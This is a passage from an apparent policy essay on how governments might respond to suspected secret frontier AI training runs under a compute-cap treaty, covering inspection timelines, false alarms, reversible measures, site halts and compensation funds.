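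A week for each vote is optimistic. The draft would let China veto the inspection. The IAEA's Board found Iran in noncompliance in June 2025 but did not vote to report that finding to the Security Council until September 2026. Fourteen days to consider other explanations may also be too short. In the Kara Sea case, American analysts recorded a tremor within minutes but took almost three weeks to accept that it was far from the Russian test site.

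Leaving the agreement would also take too long. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from a compute cap. A government that gave notice on day 78 could not start its own run until more than three months after the secret one had finished. Finke chose this period to address a different danger, that a country outside the agreement would openly build a data centre to catch up.

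Construction gives analysts more time than training does. Finke cites about four months as the record for completing a frontier data centre. In this example, 48 days pass between the first sighting and the final vote, so analysts who spotted the building early in its construction could finish the whole procedure before the chips started work. The building would not yet have broken any limit, and an innocent owner could answer their questions by registering it.

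The table also counts from the day the run began, which no outsider would know. An analyst who sees a hot building on day 30 may not know whether the run has just started or will finish next week. A government that knew the start date could wait for the inspectors and act only if they confirmed its fears, but one that doesn't know it may feel that it has to act at once.

### Acting too early

The fear of acting too late is reasonable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage. A missed training run could also be impossible to reverse. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive, so bombing the data centre on day 91 might be too late to destroy the model. If the new model helped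 its owners build a better one, their lead could grow.

A government that expects a rival's cheating to bring permanent defeat will act even when the probability of cheating is low. If it sabotages sites that each have a 30% chance of hosting a forbidden run, about seven in ten will not be hosting one. If the owners discover the sabotage, their government may retaliate or leave the agreement.

False alarms would also weaken the reason to comply. If governments cannot switch off one another's chips, as Finke assumes, the main reason to obey a compute cap is the damage a violation would do to a state's reputation. But states gain less by complying if false alarms damage their reputations anyway.

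### Acting too late

A government that has raised a false alarm may demand too much evidence the next time. American agencies underestimated Iraq's weapons programs before 1991 and overestimated them in 2002, and Bush decided not to bomb Syria's reactor in 2007 partly because of the second mistake. One country's experience over 16 years is weak evidence for a general rule, but each mistake did make the opposite mistake more likely.

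In an AI case, an earlier false alarm might lead allies to insist on hearing the inspectors' findings before acting. In the timetable above, the inspectors finish on day 71. A state that saw its rivals had become this cautious could expect to train for about ten weeks before they agreed on a response, and for longer if it delayed the inspection.

Frequent small errors at declared sites could have the same effect. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* points out that a mismatch between inspectors' records and the operator's account does not reveal its cause, which could be cheating, a mistake in the inspectors' software, or a cosmic ray that changed a single bit in memory. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as cheating, but if they accepted every excuse, a cheat could pass off violations as malfunctions. It might even cause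 harmless faults on purpose until the inspectors stopped investigating them.

### First steps that a government can undo

Researchers have worked more on detecting violations than on how to respond to them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, including a group for finding covert projects, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* leaves enforcement out of scope. A government could limit the harm from both errors by starting with measures it can reverse if it turns out to be wrong.

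The mildest response is to question the suspect privately. An accuser could also stop selling it chips or publish part of the evidence. Publicity alone can interrupt an operation. Rid and Buchanan report that after the security company Mandiant exposed a Chinese army hacking group in February 2013, the group's activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level for months. A pause that long would be a useful delay to a 90-day training run. But the operators of another hacking campaign, Careto, dismantled it within an hour of its exposure. A state about to finish a training run might rush to complete it and then wipe the records.

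Some proposals would go further by giving each party a share of the keys that others need to run their AI chips. A party could then halt a suspect's work by withholding its key, and let the work resume by returning it. This measure suits a 90-day deadline better than the others do, whereas sanctions against Iran took years to produce a deal. However, Finke does not assume that chips will have such locks, and a state that had smuggled chips for a secret project would try to obtain or make ones without them. Governments may also hesitate to let a rival shut down their hospitals' and armies' AI systems during an unrelated dispute.

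### Agreeing on evidence in advance

The parties could decide before any dispute what evidence justifies each step. Unexplained heat might be enough for a question, heat together with missing chips for an inspection, and an inspector's finding for sanctions. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends testing the equipment first to learn what usually causes false alarms, and having the operator disclose more and more until investigators can tell whether the problem came from error or malice. The system's records would help an innocent operator because they would link each piece of work to particular chips at a particular time. But the paper does not settle what procedure would satisfy both sides, and the records would cover only declared sites.

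With a fixed standard, a state that wants to cheat also knows what to avoid. If the treaty required two independent signs of a violation before an inspection, a careful state would try to hide all but one. A standard that let inspectors consider other evidence would be harder to exploit, but the accused state could more easily call it arbitrary.

A joint technical body could apply the standard, so allies would not have to take the accuser's word. Finke discusses an expert council that would decide when it is safe to raise the compute limit, and warns that governments may see such a council as a loss of sovereignty and be less willing to join. Governments might weigh the risks differently from the experts. The same objection would apply to a body that ruled on secret training, particularly if it could blame a government.

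Giving the body a narrower task would partly answer that objection. It could report whether chips at a site had been training a model and how much computation they had performed, and let governments judge who gave the orders. Its experts might agree on the first two questions, because the answers depend on logs and hardware. They would have trouble judging a government's intentions anyway, because national intelligence agencies control the intercepted calls and informants. But the body could then confirm a violation without settling the most heated part of the dispute.

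### Switching off the suspected site

The steps so far take time, and a cheating state can keep training in the meantime. A temporary halt would prevent this. If the accuser requested a halt along with its first question on day 44, and the site complied within two days, the run would stop about halfway through. Investigators could then take as long as they needed. The state would still have a half-trained model, and would have used hundreds of times the permitted computation, but it could not finish the run at that site.

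A halt is also fairly easy to check. Outsiders could tell from the drop in heat that a 650-megawatt site had shut down, and its owner would not have to let anyone in or reveal what the chips had been doing. An innocent developer could save its work and resume later. A state's refusal to halt would therefore be stronger evidence against it than a refusal to let foreign inspectors into the site, although it might have good reasons to refuse if the site served customers or the armed forces.

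The owner would pay for the delay. If an hour's use of one H100-equivalent is worth $2, shutting down 500,000 of them costs $24 million a day. A halt from day 46 until the inspectors finished on day 71 would cost about $600 million. A rival could abuse the rule by making accusations to delay a competitor, so a treaty might require more evidence for a halt than for a question, end each halt automatically after a few weeks, and limit how many one party can request. A cheat might accept the halt and move the work to another hidden site, but only if it has spare chips there.

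### Compensating the innocent

An innocent state would accept a halt more readily if somebody paid for its losses. The Yinhe's shipping line claimed nearly $13 million after the 1993 search found nothing, which is much less than an idle data centre would cost. In the earlier example of a thousand monitored sites, ten of the eleven alarms were false. If every alarm led to a data centre halt as long and expensive as the one discussed here, the ten innocent owners would lose about $600 million each, or $6 billion in total.

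Making the accuser pay would discourage honest accusations as well as reckless ones. The risk of having to pay may be one reason no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A fund that all the parties paid into could compensate innocent owners without punishing the accuser for an honest mistake. The accuser would pay only if it had invented evidence or hidden facts that contradicted its accusation.

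The fund would also need a rule for inspections that found nothing, because a state that moved its chips in time could otherwise break the agreement and then collect from the fund. Owners should therefore have to show what the site had been used for, which would be easy for a company with complete records and much harder for one that had lost them.
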